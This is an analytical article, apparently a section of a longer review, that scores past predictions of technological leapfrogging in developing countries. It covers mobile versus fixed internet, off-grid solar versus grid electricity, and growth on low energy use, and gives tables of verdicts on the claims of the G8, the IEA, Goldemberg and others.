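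Data limits also restrict what people can do with mobile internet. The average mobile broadband subscription in a low-income country carries 3.4 gigabytes a month, compared with 20 in high-income countries. Assuming 0.7 gigabytes an hour, 3.4 gigabytes is enough for about five hours of standard-quality video. The difference in total data use is larger, because many people in high-income countries also have a fixed connection at home and use it for most of their video.

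A farmer who would otherwise have no internet gains a great deal from a phone, and few of the people Uimonen wrote about would ever have bought a computer. The criticism applies more to students and businesses. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organization, thinks Africa partly leapfrogged in telephony but notes that businesses generally need the speed and reliability of fiber and other fixed lines.

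Customers who can afford a fixed connection tend to buy one. In the first quarter of 2026, Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecommunications company, added more broadband subscribers than Starlink had gained in the country since its launch, according to *Safaricom's subscriber surge shows fibre still rules Kenya internet* (Abuya, 2026). China, which grew much richer over the period, now has more than 600 million fixed broadband lines. Countries that skipped landlines seem to have done so permanently, because nobody with a mobile phone needs a wire to make a call. But some countries may only have delayed building fixed broadband until they could afford it.

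### The verdicts

Knight gave no date beyond "overnight", so his prediction should have come true by 2015. By then Africa had largely skipped copper lines, and wireless networks carried most of its phone calls. But TelecomLead's figures imply that only about 15 percent of Africans were using mobile internet that year. His prediction therefore came true for phone calls but not for the internet, which was the subject of the article that quoted him.

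Google gave no deadline for Loon, so the twenty-year rule keeps the claim open until 2033, even though the company has abandoned the project and nobody else offers balloon internet on that scale.

| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Knight, 1995: Africa can skip copper for fiber and wireless and get close to the leading edge | 2015 | Partly |
| WiMAX Forum, 2008: WiMAX will serve 133 million users as an alternative to cable and telephone-line broadband | 2012 | Did not |
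| Google, 2013: balloons will connect places that ground networks don't reach | 2033 | Too early; project closed in 2021 |
| Negroponte, 1993: a billion people online by the end of 2000 | 2000 | Not a leapfrogging claim; happened about five years late |
| Uimonen, 1997: individual access is unrealistic for most people in poorer countries | 2017 | Not a leapfrogging claim; right about computers, wrong about phones |
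| Negroponte, 1999: e-commerce will spread faster in the developing world | 2019 | Not a leapfrogging claim; true of China, but not of most low-income countries |
| Negroponte, 2005: at least 100 million cheap laptops within a few years | About 2008 | Not a leapfrogging claim; about 3 million delivered in a decade, with no gain in test scores in Peru |

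## Solar power instead of the electricity grid

Mobile phones spread through villages without electricity, and many people expected rooftop solar panels to bring power in a similar way, without the grid of power stations and lines that rich countries spent much of the twentieth century building. ESMAP's *Access to Electricity*, a chapter of the 2026 Tracking SDG 7 report from the World Bank's energy program and its partners, puts the number of people without electricity at 1.1 billion in 2010 and 655 million in 2024. In sub-Saharan Africa the number hardly changed, falling from 565 million to 563 million, because population growth nearly matched the number of people who gained power.

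### Three ways to power a village

A solar home system is a kit for one household, with a panel, a battery and a few appliances. A mini-grid is a small power station with its own wires to the homes and shops of a village or district. New mini-grids are mostly solar, while many older ones run on hydropower or diesel. Grid extension means running a line from the national network.

ESMAP sorts household electricity supply into tiers by power (how much can run at once, in watts) and energy (how much a household can use in a day, in watt-hours). Tier 1 covers lighting and phone charging, and Tier 2 adds a fan and a television. The table gives the minimum figures for each tier, along with rough cost estimates.

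| Option | Usual tiers | Power | Energy per day | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar home system | 1 to 2, sometimes lower | 3 to 50 watts | 12 to 200 watt-hours | Often over $1 |
| Mini-grid | 3 to 5 | 200 to 2,000 watts | 1,000 to 8,200 watt-hours | About $0.40 for a well-run solar one |
| Grid extension | 3 to 5 | 200 to 2,000 watts | 1,000 to 8,200 watt-hours | Customers often pay $0.05 to $0.25, which may not cover the line |

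Solar home systems can be the cheapest choice for people who use little electricity, even though they look expensive in the last column. For example, a $100 kit that supplied 40 watt-hours a day for five years would provide 73 kilowatt-hours at $1.37 each. If extending the grid cost $1,000 per household, the line lasted 30 years and the power itself cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household would pay $2.38 per kilowatt-hour for grid power if it used 40 watt-hours a day and 19 cents if it used 1,000, ignoring interest.

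Predictions that villages would skip the grid were partly predictions that villagers would want little electricity. The International Energy Agency set its minimum for a rural household at 250 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to run a fan, a phone and two bulbs for about five hours a day. This is about 685 watt-hours a day, more than three times the minimum for Tier 2.

### The predictions

In 2000 the G8, a group of eight large economies, set up the G8 Renewable Energy Task Force, made up of officials, executives and campaigners and co-chaired by the chairman of the oil company Shell. Its *Final Report* (2001) called renewables "often the lowest cost option" for household and village power in rural areas of developing countries. The report said that with concerted action, renewables could bring electricity to up to 300 million rural people within a decade. It counted a person as served at 30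 watts of installed capacity, or 150 watts for a family of five.

The task force's headline goal was to serve up to a billion people, which the head of the UN's environment agency called "visionary and courageous", according to UN News' *UN environment agency welcomes G-8 task force report on renewable energy* (2001). But 500 million of them were people connected to grids, and another 200 million would get more efficient ways to cook with wood and other traditional fuels. Only the remaining 300 million were supposed to get power without the grid.

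Greenpeace's *Power to tackle poverty* (2001) describes a campaign with The Body Shop, a cosmetics chain, that asked governments to supply two billion poor people with renewable energy within a decade. Greenpeace included grid-connected supply among its solutions, so it was not predicting that villages would skip the grid.

The IEA's *Energy for All* (2011) is the source of the much-repeated figure that mini-grids and stand-alone systems would supply 70 percent of rural areas. The figure comes from a scenario describing the cheapest way to give everyone electricity by 2030. But in its central forecast, the agency expected a billion people to be without electricity in 2030, 154 million of them in India.

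In 2014 the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, projected that off-grid companies would serve half of all people receiving "clean energy services" by 2030. The International Energy Agency's *Energy Access Outlook 2017* also projected, in its central scenario, that off-grid systems and mini-grids would provide almost half of new access by 2030. It estimated that decentralized systems would be the cheapest choice for three-quarters of the additional connections needed in sub-Saharan Africa to reach everyone. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, noted that critics had accused the agency of repeatedly underestimating solar power, which made its optimism more striking.

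### How people got power from 2000 to 2016

Nearly 1.2 billion people gained electricity between 2000 and 2016, and the IEA found that almost all of them got it from the main grid. Fossil fuels generated the power for 70 percent of them. According to REN21, a renewable energy network, off-grid and mini-grid renewables made up about 6 percent of new connections between 2012 and 2016. The Breakthrough Institute's *Looking for Leapfrogs*, a skeptical reply to a report on clean energy in emerging markets, cites a World Bank finding that 80 percent of electrification from 2010 to 2012 was in cities, which usually have a grid.

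Even if off-grid renewables had supplied 6 percent of new access throughout the sixteen years, they would have reached only about 72 million people by five years after the task force's deadline, less than a quarter of its 300 million. The more than 300 million people served by small hydropower plants in China don't show that the goal was met, even though the task force counted small hydropower as renewable. Many of those plants feed the central grid, and China had been building them for decades before 2001.

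India accounted for 500 million of the people who gained access to electricity. In 2005 its government began a rural program that paid up to 90 percent of the capital costs and gave free connections to households below the poverty line. In April 2018 it announced that every village had electricity, though it counted a village as electrified once a tenth of its households were connected. A second program, launched in 2017, connected more than 26 million households in about two years, almost all of them to the grid. Coal generated 75 percent of the new supply in India up to 2016, according to a Carbon Brief article republished by Sonnenseite.

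The IEA's 2011 forecast for India underestimated how far the grid would spread. It expected 16 percent of rural Indians to lack power in 2030. By 2024, only 16 million rural people in all of Central and Southern Asia lacked it, down from 383 million in 2010. India's villages are large and close together, so each new line could serve many homes, and the government was willing to pay for lines that customers' bills would not cover.

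### Dharnai and the demand for "real" electricity

In July 2014, Greenpeace opened a solar micro-grid in Dharnai, a village of about 2,400 people in the Indian state of Bihar that had been without grid power for about three decades. The micro-grid had 100 kilowatts of panels, with batteries for the evening, and served about 450 homes as well as shops, street lights and water pumps. Greenpeace presented it as a model for other villages.

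When the politician Nitish Kumar visited the project, villagers demanded "real" electricity, meaning the grid, and they got it soon afterwards. In *Coal Trumps Solar in India* (2015), Gayathri Vaidyanathan reported that the solar power cost several times as much as subsidized grid power, and that residents had been told not to run refrigerators and other heavy appliances on it. Many households stopped using the micro-grid, and its batteries wore out. By 2021, reporters found people keeping cattle at the solar station.

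Dharnai had about 42 watts of panels per person, more than the G8 task force required to count people as "served", but its residents still wanted the grid. The comparison is unfair to the micro-grid because grid power was subsidized, so the two prices didn't reflect the two costs. But a company that builds a mini-grid has to compete with the subsidized price. Its main risk is that the grid may arrive before customers have paid for the panels.

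Research in Kenya suggests that Dharnai's residents were not unusual in wanting more power. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram compared rural households in *Appliance Ownership and Aspirations among Electric Grid and Home Solar Households in Kenya* (2016). Homes with solar systems used them mainly for lights, phone charging and other small devices, while homes on the grid owned a wider range of appliances. Many of the appliances people wanted next needed more power than a typical solar home system could supply. Households on the grid also tend to be richer, which partly explains why they own a wider range of appliances.

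The same three economists also tested what a grid connection is worth by offering connections at randomly chosen prices in 150 Kenyan communities. Nearly every household accepted a free connection, but most turned one down even at less than half the usual price. The researchers later found that being connected had little effect on income, health or schooling. These results weaken the case for building the grid more than the case for skipping it. Rural Kenyans wanted appliances that solar kits couldn't run, but many couldn't afford those appliances or a grid connection.

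### What counts as electricity in Africa

Off-grid solar has done better in sub-Saharan Africa since the late 2010s, but estimates of its share of new electricity connections vary widely. ESMAP calculated in 2024 that off-grid solar made up 55 percent of the region's new connections between 2020 and 2022. The IEA found that the grid and mini-grids supplied nearly 90 percent of new connections in 2024, which leaves little more than 10 percent for solar home systems.

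The two sets of statistics cover different years, but the difference in how they define access matters more. pv magazine's *Slow progress on access to electricity in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) explains that most new solar users had systems of up to 10 watts, which the IEA doesn't count as access. ESMAP's Tier 1 of access begins at 3 watts. A family with a 6-watt kit can therefore count as having electricity in one set of statistics but not the other.

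Estimates of the total number of users vary even more. ESMAP estimates that 449 million people worldwide used Tier 1 or Tier 2 solar products in 2024. It scales up from sales by companies affiliated with the industry association GOGLA, assuming that they have 29 percent of the market. About 35 percent of users also have a grid connection and keep solar as a backup. ESMAP and GOGLA's *Off-Grid Solar Market Trends Report 2026* (2026) counts only users of the affiliated companies' products, 149 million people in 2025, of whom 98 million have at least Tier 1 access. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that 31 million people living off the grid had quality-verified solar home systems in 2024, and it counts no other users.

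Some countries have relied on off-grid solar. ESMAP reports that between 2015 and 2023 off-grid solar connected an additional 20 percent of Kenya's population, more than 30 percent of Uganda's and more than 10 percent of Rwanda's. But nearly half of the solar home systems that affiliated companies sold in sub-Saharan Africa in 2025 went to just three countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia.

Mini-grids have spread more slowly. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) cited IEA analysis that they could be the cheapest way to supply more than a third of the 1.1 billion people then without power. ESMAP's best estimate is that mini-grids of all kinds, including old hydropower and diesel systems, serve 48 million people. The International Renewable Energy Agency counts fewer than 14 million people served by renewable mini-grids, and that number barely grew in 2024.

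Progress was faster in 2025, according to *A record number of people in Africa gained electricity access in 2025* (Cozzi, Wetzel and colleagues, 2026). *Rekordmange fikk strøm i Afrika* (Øvrebø, 2026), which reports on the same IEA data, says the number of people without power in sub-Saharan Africa fell by 8 million that year. More households joined the grid, and simple solar systems and mini-grids also grew strongly, so Africa seems to be building both the grid and alternatives to it.

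### The solar booms in Pakistan and Africa

Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember. The power stations on its grid had a total capacity of about 46 gigawatts, although a panel produces much less over a year than a power station of the same capacity can. Nobody had planned this boom. Chinese panels became very cheap just as Pakistan's electricity prices rose steeply, so factories, farmers with diesel pumps and better-off households bought panels to cut their bills.

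Few of these buyers were skipping the grid. The number of Pakistanis without electricity fell from 64 million in 2009 to 11 million in 2024, so most customers for solar panels already had a grid connection. Most also kept that connection for use at night. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis estimated that Pakistan imported 1.25 gigawatt-hours of lithium batteries in 2024, enough to store about four minutes of full output from that year's panels. Many homes also have older lead-acid batteries, but these usually cover only short power cuts.

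Africa's boom came slightly later. Its solar imports from China have grown 28-fold since 2017 and its installed solar capacity eightfold, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Solar Boom Shifts From Mega-Projects to Small-Scale Systems* (2026), which reports on the IEA's latest World Energy Outlook. Nigeria, Algeria, Kenya and Senegal each added more than a gigawatt in 2025. Fazal (2026), in *Africa Solar Installations to Surge 45% to Record 17 GW in 2026*, reports a forecast of 17 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, which is about 11 watts for each of the continent's roughly 1.5 billion people.

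An analysis by Ember and the African Tech Futures Lab found that official statistics omit many small systems (Willis, 2026, *Africa’s hidden solar boom revealed*). Industry figures also differ. A 45 percent rise to 17 gigawatts implies that Africa added almost 12 gigawatts in 2025. But the Africa Solar Industry Association, cited in Down To Earth's *Africa now leading global solar growth*, put total capacity at 23.4 gigawatts after growth of 26 percent, which implies fewer than 5 gigawatts added. The most likely explanation is that the association's total leaves out many rooftop systems.

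Much of this solar power also supplements the grid. In Nigeria and South Africa, solar generators have become an important source of power for businesses, which often have a grid connection that fails for hours at a time. A shop that uses solar panels by day and the grid by night depends less on the grid but still needs a connection to it.

This can hurt electricity companies, because most of their costs don't fall when sales do. Suppose a company has fixed costs of $600 million a year, pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for fuel and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It has to charge 11 cents per kilowatt-hour to break even. If solar panels reduce its sales by a fifth, that rises to 12.5 cents, and the higher price leads more customers to buy panels. Customers who can't afford panels pay more for the same lines. Pakistan is especially exposed because its government promised private power stations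 fixed payments whether or not anyone uses their electricity. In March 2025 a government committee approved cutting what new rooftop solar owners are paid for surplus power from 27 rupees per kilowatt-hour to 10.

Many African utilities sell power to poor households for less than it costs to supply, so they would save money if those households used solar instead. But solar panels appeal most to large customers, whose payments often help to cover the losses on small ones. A solar boom in the cities could therefore slow the grid's spread to villages by leaving utilities with less money for new lines. Those villages might skip the grid if they can afford solar themselves, but otherwise they would remain without power.

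### Were the early predictions right but premature?

Defenders of the early predictions can argue that they were right about the technology but came too early. Solar panels cost several dollars a watt in 2001 and about ten cents by 2024. If price was the obstacle, off-grid solar should have spread quickly once panels became cheap, and in some ways it has. GOGLA's *Record Sales Highlight Off-Grid Solar’s Critical Role in Electrification* (2026) reports that affiliated companies sold more than 10 million kits in 2025, the most ever.

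Most users of off-grid solar have little more than a few lights and a phone charger, which is not enough to replace the grid. Of the 449 million people in ESMAP's 2024 estimate, 290 million had only Tier 1 systems. The number with Tier 2 systems grew by a fifth that year, to 159 million, but a Tier 2 system can supply as little as 200 watt-hours a day, less than a third of the IEA's minimum for a rural household. Cheaper panels help only partly, because the price of a kit also covers the battery, the appliances, delivery to a remote village and credit, which have not become cheaper at the same rate. The World Bank's *Off-Grid Solar Gains Ground as Least-Cost Driver of Energy Access* (2026) estimates that only one in three households without electricity can afford an entry-level system on a payment plan, and another third can do so only with difficulty.

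Bangladesh tested off-grid solar early and on a large scale. A national program installed about 4 million solar home systems, and roughly 13 percent of the population gained electricity from off-grid solar. Then the grid reached most of those villages, sales collapsed and many customers stopped paying their installments. More than 99 percent of Bangladeshis now have electricity. The solar systems did not replace the grid, but they were still worth buying because they gave people electricity years before it arrived. ESMAP cites an estimate that the program produced net benefits of $1.5 billion.

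The argument for solar instead of the grid is strongest in remote parts of Africa, where homes are far apart and no power line is likely to arrive soon. ESMAP calculates that off-grid solar is the cheapest option for 398 million people, but the 2024 edition of its report gave the same number, and even the cheapest option has to be paid for. *Solar market set for Africa boom, says report* (Bruton, 2026) covers a forecast that sub-Saharan Africa's off-grid solar market will grow by 450 percent by 2035, though some of those sales will be to people who already have grid electricity.

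### The verdicts

The G8 task force's prediction did not come true. It was conditional on governments acting together, which they largely failed to do, so a lenient scorer might leave it out. It can't reasonably count as a success, even if off-grid solar has since reached 300 million people, because the deadline was 2011.

The Sierra Club's and the IEA's predictions are for 2030. The Sierra Club expected solar home systems to become a market of $5 billion to $7 billion a year. Sales of all off-grid solar products were $3.8 billion in 2023, according to ESMAP's *Off-Grid Solar Market Trends*, so that prediction may prove roughly right. The expected boom in mini-grids looks much less likely.

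The IEA's forecast was inaccurate at first, because India connected more than 100 million people to the grid in the first two years. It could still prove nearly right if very small solar kits are counted, but the agency's definition of access excludes them. By that definition, solar home systems account for far less than half of new connections, even in sub-Saharan Africa. Mini-grids would have to make up the shortfall, but so far they have grown too slowly.

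| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| G8 task force, 2001: renewables could bring electricity to up to 300 million rural people | 2011 | Did not |
| Sierra Club, 2014: off-grid companies will serve half of those receiving clean energy services | 2030 | Too early |
| IEA, 2017: off-grid systems and mini-grids will provide almost half of new access | 2030 | Too early; well behind by the IEA's own definition |
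| Greenpeace, 2001: renewable energy can reach two billion poor people within ten years | 2011 | Not a leapfrogging claim; fell far short |
| IEA, 2011: supplying everyone would mean off-grid systems or mini-grids in 70 percent of rural areas | 2030 | Not a leapfrogging claim; a scenario, not a forecast |
| IEA, 2011: a billion people will still lack electricity in 2030 | 2030 | Not a leapfrogging claim; too pessimistic so far, mainly because of India's grid |

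## Getting richer on less energy than rich countries once used

Villagers who relied on solar kits instead of the grid mostly had very little electricity. The Brazilian physicist José Goldemberg proposed a leap without that sacrifice, in which whole countries would reach a good standard of living without ever using energy as heavily as rich countries had. His *Leapfrogging strategies for developing countries* urged them to "leapfrog the technologies used by industrialized countries in the past" by adopting efficient equipment early in their development. Energy for Growth Hub's *Assessing potential energy leapfrogs* (2024) traces the idea's influence to a paper Goldemberg wrote in 1998, but he had been working on it since the 1980s.

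He wanted countries to skip the peak in energy intensity, the energy a country uses for each dollar of GDP. In his account, energy intensity rises while a country builds its heavy industry, peaks, and then falls as services grow and equipment improves. He thought latecomers had lower peaks because they could start with better factories and vehicles. But he noted that energy intensity was still rising in most developing countries, partly because rich countries had foisted outdated technology on them.

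### One kilowatt per person

*Basic needs and much more, with one kilowatt per capita* (Goldemberg, Johansson and colleagues, 1985) had already quantified the idea, and its title summarizes the argument. The kilowatt is an average rate of energy use per person, day and night, counting everything a country's homes, factories and vehicles use. Over a year it comes to 8,760 kilowatt-hours, or about 32 gigajoules. People in developing countries then used an average of 0.9 kilowatts, nearly half of it from firewood and other fuels that nobody bought or sold. The average in industrialized countries was 4.9 kilowatts.

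Williams, one of the four researchers, explained the calculation in a separate paper, *A Global End Use Energy Strategy* (1985). It describes an imaginary warm country where people make, travel and consume about as much as western Europeans did in the 1970s. The researchers multiplied the amount of each activity by the energy it would need per unit with the best equipment on the market, or with equipment that companies could bring to market within about ten years. The total was about 1 kilowatt per person. Western Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand used 2.3 kilowatts per person in 1975, not counting heating.

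More efficient technology could raise living standards without using more energy. Cooking with wood used 250 to 500 watts per person on average, because most of the heat escaped, while cooking with gas used about 50. The most efficient refrigerator of 1982 needed less than a third of the electricity of the average American one, and compact fluorescent bulbs needed a quarter as much as ordinary bulbs. A few savings were more speculative, such as those from two Swedish steelmaking processes still in development.

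In his scenario for 2020, Williams applied the figure to all developing countries and assumed that industrialized countries would halve their use to 2.5 kilowatts. He used it to argue that such a future was feasible, "not as a forecast." He also warned that it would take a lot of capital and, in rich countries, new government policies.

### Energy use and living standards around 2020

The European Union came close to the figure for industrialized countries. Its citizens each use an average of 84 gigajoules a year, or 2.7 kilowatts, according to *Industrialization and Energy Demand* (Semieniuk, 2026), a working paper for the German research institute IMK.

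International Energy Agency statistics imply that people in developing countries used an average of slightly more than 1 kilowatt each around 2020, but most of them did not live like western Europeans in the 1970s. China was getting close to western Europe's 1970s income, and it used about 2 kilowatts per person. Africans used less than 0.8 kilowatts each, and their average income was less than a third of the world average.

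The match in energy use is also weak evidence for the scenario because more conventional forecasters had expected about the same. Williams assumed that developing countries would use 1.3 kilowatts of primary energy per person, which includes losses in power stations and on the way to users. This was exactly the average of two scenarios from the World Energy Conference, an industry body. His scenario differed from those two in how well people would live on that energy.

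A few countries have come close to what the four researchers described. Costa Rica reached an average income similar to that of western Europe in the 1970s while using about 1 kilowatt per person. But it is warm, so it needs little heating, and it imports most of its steel, cars and machinery, which other countries use their own energy to make. Not every country can rely on others for that energy at the same time.

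### Scientific American and Shell

In September 1990, *Scientific American* published a special issue on energy with forecasts for 2020. In one article, Goldemberg and Amulya Reddy, another of the four researchers, predicted that better materials and more efficient technology would let developing countries avoid the high peaks in energy intensity seen over the previous 150 years.

The Australian consultancy Frontier Economics later checked the forecasts in a three-part review, *Energy for Planet Earth* (2020), whose part on energy intensity followed in 2021. The review found the magazine's forecast of total energy demand reasonably accurate, although China, India and other poor countries grew much faster than expected and used energy to do so. It concluded that Reddy and Goldemberg were right about energy intensity and, if anything, too cautious. By 2015, energy intensity in developing countries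 was lower than in the rich countries they had studied.

This is a real success, but it doesn't show that developing countries skipped a stage. Frontier Economics compared rich and poor countries in the same year, when the poor ones had less of almost everything that uses energy. It also found that energy intensity in developing countries was relatively high in 1990 and then fell quickly, in large part because of China. Goldemberg himself noted that China's energy intensity was falling rapidly, so China had already gone through a peak instead of avoiding it.

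Energy companies have used similar assumptions in their planning. The economist Arthur van Benthem spent a couple of years on the team that wrote Shell's long-term energy scenarios. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *Leapfrog or Backfire?*, he recalled that the team assumed efficient technology would make China's energy use grow more slowly than rich countries' energy use had when they were developing. He later tested this assumption.

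### How to test for a leap

Economists usually test for energy leapfrogging with the income elasticity of energy demand, which is the percentage change in energy use that goes with a 1 percent change in income. Liddle and Huntington (2020), in *Prices, Income and Energy Demand*, give the standard equation for estimating it:

ln E = a + b ln Y + c ln P

E is energy use per person, Y is income per person, P is the price of energy, ln is the natural logarithm and b is the income elasticity. The equation includes price because people use less energy when it becomes expensive, and leaving price out would mix its effect into the estimate of b.

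People replace cars and boilers slowly, so many economists add last year's energy use to the equation, multiplied by a number d. The long-run elasticity is then b / (1 − d). If b is 0.2 and d is 0.75, a 1 percent rise in income increases energy use by 0.2 percent in the first year and eventually by 0.8 percent.

Suppose a country's income per person doubles. With an elasticity of 1.2, its energy use rises by a factor of 2.3 and its energy intensity goes up by 15 percent. With an elasticity of 1, energy use doubles and energy intensity stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.7, energy use rises by a factor of 1.6 and energy intensity falls by 19 percent.

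Falling energy intensity isn't enough to show leapfrogging, because rich countries may have had the same elasticity when they were poorer. In an invented example, a rich country went from $4,000 to $8,000 per person in the 1960s while its energy use rose from 30 to 52 gigajoules per person. A latecomer that goes from 20 to 35 gigajoules over the same income range uses about a third less energy at each end, although its use rises by about the same percentage. Another that goes from 30 to 42 gigajoules starts with the same energy use as the rich country, but its use rises less. Both latecomers have leapfrogged, the first in its level of energy use and the second in its elasticity.

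Goldemberg cited a 1991 Brazilian government plan as an example of leapfrogging. The government expected the economy to grow 4.3 percent a year until 2010. On past trends, energy use would grow 4.8 percent a year, but more conservation, natural gas and modern uses of plant fuels would slow that to 3.8 percent, lowering the ratio of energy growth to economic growth from 1.1 to 0.9. Goldemberg described this as a 30 percent reduction in energy use, but it was a 30 percent reduction in the increase. Total use in 2010 would have been 18 percent lower. Brazil's economy actually grew by about 3 percent a year, and its energy use grew slightly faster than that. Energy use was lower than planned because the economy grew more slowly than expected.

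### Van Benthem's result

Van Benthem's test in *Energy Leapfrogging* (2015) used data on 76 countries and eight sectors of their economies from 1960 to 2006. He compared today's poorer countries with rich countries in earlier years, when those countries had similar incomes, between $3,500 and $10,000 per person. One of his examples compares China in the 2010s with Spain around 1960.

He found no leapfrogging of either kind. At the same income, poorer countries used no less energy than rich ones had, and their elasticity was no lower. He estimated the elasticity in five ways that differed in how they allowed for changes over time. The estimates ranged from 0.67 to 1.02 for poorer countries and from 0.22 to 0.87 for rich countries in the past. Poorer countries had the higher elasticity in all five, though the difference was never statistically significant.

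The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate leap. Without an adjustment for time, the elasticities were 0.73 and 0.63, a difference of 0.10 with a margin of error of about 0.4. The true elasticity in poorer countries could therefore have been 0.3 lower than in rich ones. Van Benthem also cautions that his figures describe the correlation between energy use and income and don't cleanly measure cause and effect. That matters less for forecasters, who mainly need the correlation.

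### Why efficient machines did not lower the total

Individual machines have become more efficient, so something must have offset the energy savings. Van Benthem's main explanation is that people now buy more energy-using goods than people with the same income did in the past. In the Breakthrough Institute interview, he gives the example of a small Suzuki sold in India for $3,500. It goes much further on a gallon than an American car of the 1920s, but it is far cheaper, so many more Indians can afford one.

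If each car uses half as much fuel but three times as many households have one, total fuel use rises by half. Cheap air conditioners and screens also add uses of energy that hardly existed when rich countries had incomes similar to those of poorer countries today.

Some industry has also moved to poorer countries, so their energy figures include the energy used to make goods for people in richer countries. Van Benthem examined each sector separately and found that this shift could not fully explain why the expected energy savings were missing.

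Efficiency can also increase energy use more directly, because it makes driving or cooling cheaper and leaves people with money to spend on other things. Semieniuk cites recent research suggesting that this "rebound effect" may cancel more than half of the expected savings across a whole economy. That would explain much of the difference between the four researchers' scenario and what happened in China. The researchers fixed the amount of travel, steel and refrigeration in advance and made each more efficient, so they did not account for people responding by using more.

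### A study that found leapfrogging

Brantley Liddle and Hillard Huntington came to a different conclusion with newer data in their 2019 working paper, *Leap-Frogging and Energy Consumption*. They studied about 60 countries from 1960 to 2016 and found that developing countries' growth used less energy than rich countries' growth had at the same income. By their rough estimate, leapfrogging had lowered the growth of energy use outside the rich countries by about 35 percent.

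That is a large saving, but energy use would still rise. If a country's energy use would otherwise have grown 4 percent a year, a 35 percent reduction lowers the growth rate to 2.6 percent. Over 20 years, energy use would grow by 67 percent instead of 119 percent.

The two economists warned that their result depended on how they matched countries by income and on their rules for when a technology could have reached latecomers. Two years later they published the research under a more cautious title that distinguishes better technology from leapfrogging by the whole economy, *There's technology improvement, but is there economy-wide energy leapfrogging?* (Liddle and Huntington, 2021). Semieniuk, who doubts that poor countries can grow on little energy, still cites the article as some evidence for leapfrogging.

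### How the studies could disagree

The two studies have different price data for the years that matter most. According to Liddle and Huntington, van Benthem's data on the prices people paid for energy began in 1978. Liddle and Huntington collected prices for rich countries from the 1960s and 1970s, and for developing countries up to 2016. By 1978, most of today's rich countries had passed $10,000 per person. Energy had also become much more expensive after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and rich countries responded strongly. If an estimate misses some of this response, its income elasticity could be too low, which would make rich countries look thriftier with energy than they were and hide a leap by latecomers.

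Matching countries by income is difficult. Darandary and Mikayilov, in *Does the income elasticity of energy demand vary*, studied 111 countries and found that the income elasticity of energy demand falls as countries get richer, eventually to zero. Van Benthem's income range is wide. If most of his poorer countries were near $4,000 and most of his rich ones near $9,000, the rich ones would have a lower elasticity simply because they were richer. But economists disagree about this pattern, and Liddle and Huntington estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 at all levels of development.

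Whether a leap appears in the results could also depend on the mix of countries in the sample. Liddle and Huntington describe a 2002 study of 96 countries, which Huntington co-wrote. Its estimates of the elasticity were about 0.5 for developing countries that imported oil and grew slowly, about 1 for those that grew steadily, and well above 1 for oil exporters.

Another difficulty is whether to count firewood. Burke and Csereklyei (2016) found that household energy use hardly rises with income if the total includes wood and similar fuels, especially in poor countries. Suppose a villager uses 400 watts of wood and 50 watts of modern energy, then switches to 50 watts of gas for cooking and 150 watts of other modern energy. Modern energy use has quadrupled, but total energy use has fallen by more than half. In Semieniuk's figures, Bangladesh's economy grew 2.9-fold between 2000 and 2018, while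 its use of modern energy grew 3.2-fold and its use of all energy 2.3-fold. Its energy intensity therefore rose if only modern energy is counted, but fell if wood is included.

Finally, the answer depends on which early starters the latecomers are compared with. Reddy and Goldemberg had in mind the coal-burning economies of the nineteenth century, such as Britain. Van Benthem's data start in 1960, when a country with an income of $5,000 was more likely to resemble Spain, which had industrialized late and with better machines. Latecomers could easily have used less energy than Victorian Britain did at the same income, even if they used no less than Spain.

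### Africa in climate scenarios

Assuming that poorer countries will grow on much less energy matters for climate policy because it makes cutting emissions look easier. The models behind the 2022 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produce scenarios in which the world limits warming to about 1.5°C. Semieniuk found that in all of these scenarios, average income in Africa rises by 2050 to near or above the current world average, which is about China's level today. But in almost none of them does Africa's annual energy use exceed 25 gigajoules per person. That is 0.8 kilowatts, which is less than the four researchers proposed in 1985 and less than half of what China uses per person.

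Semieniuk compared these scenarios with 16 countries that had industrialized or recently grown fast, from the United States and Sweden in the nineteenth century to Vietnam and Ethiopia in the twenty-first. In nearly all of them, manufacturing led the growth and energy use rose at least as fast as GDP. Between 1971 and 2018, Malaysia's economy grew 15-fold and its use of modern energy grew 20-fold. By contrast, in one of the IPCC's main scenarios, Africa's economy grows 6.5-fold in 30 years while its energy use grows 2.5-fold. In three others, Africa's energy use hardly changes.

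He attributes the difference to the models' assumption that poor countries catch up with rich ones more or less automatically. The models don't represent the shift from farming to manufacturing, which has usually made catching up possible and uses a lot of energy. One team of economists did expect energy use to rise rapidly during industrialization, but several other models borrowed only its GDP figures and made their own assumptions about energy. Semieniuk, Taylor and colleagues (2020) had made a similar criticism in *Plausible Energy Patterns in a Growing Global Economy With Climate Policy*, pointing out that 84 percent of people live in low- and middle-income countries, which are still industrializing.

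The historical comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Semieniuk left firewood out of his historical figures, while the scenarios' energy totals normally include it. Firewood makes up a large part of Africa's energy use today. As Africans switch to gas and electricity, their total energy use could stay flat for a while even as they use much more modern energy. Semieniuk also lists figures that include wood for eight recent cases, and in five of them energy use grew more slowly than GDP. Between 2005 and 2018, Ethiopia's economy grew 3.6-fold while its energy use grew only 1.5-fold, which is close to what the scenarios assume.

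But a country can replace its firewood only once, and Ethiopia is still poor. Botswana and Malaysia, which have become much richer, used 15 and 17 times as much energy in 2018 as in 1971, even with wood included. Future growth may need less energy than theirs did, because electric motors waste less than engines. Semieniuk concludes that Africa will probably either use much more energy than the models assume or grow much more slowly than they assume.

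### The verdicts

Reddy and Goldemberg's prediction partly came true. As they predicted, energy intensity in developing countries ended up well below the peaks rich countries had once reached. But China had already been through a peak of its own, and in several fast-growing countries, modern energy use still grew faster than the economy for a time.

Brazil's plan did not come true because the country's income fell well short of what was promised. The remaining entries are scenarios or assumptions, so they are not counted in the base rate.

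| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and Goldemberg, 1990: developing countries will avoid the high peaks in energy intensity of earlier industrializers | 2020 | Partly |
| Brazil's government, 1991: energy use will grow more slowly than the economy | 2010 | Did not |
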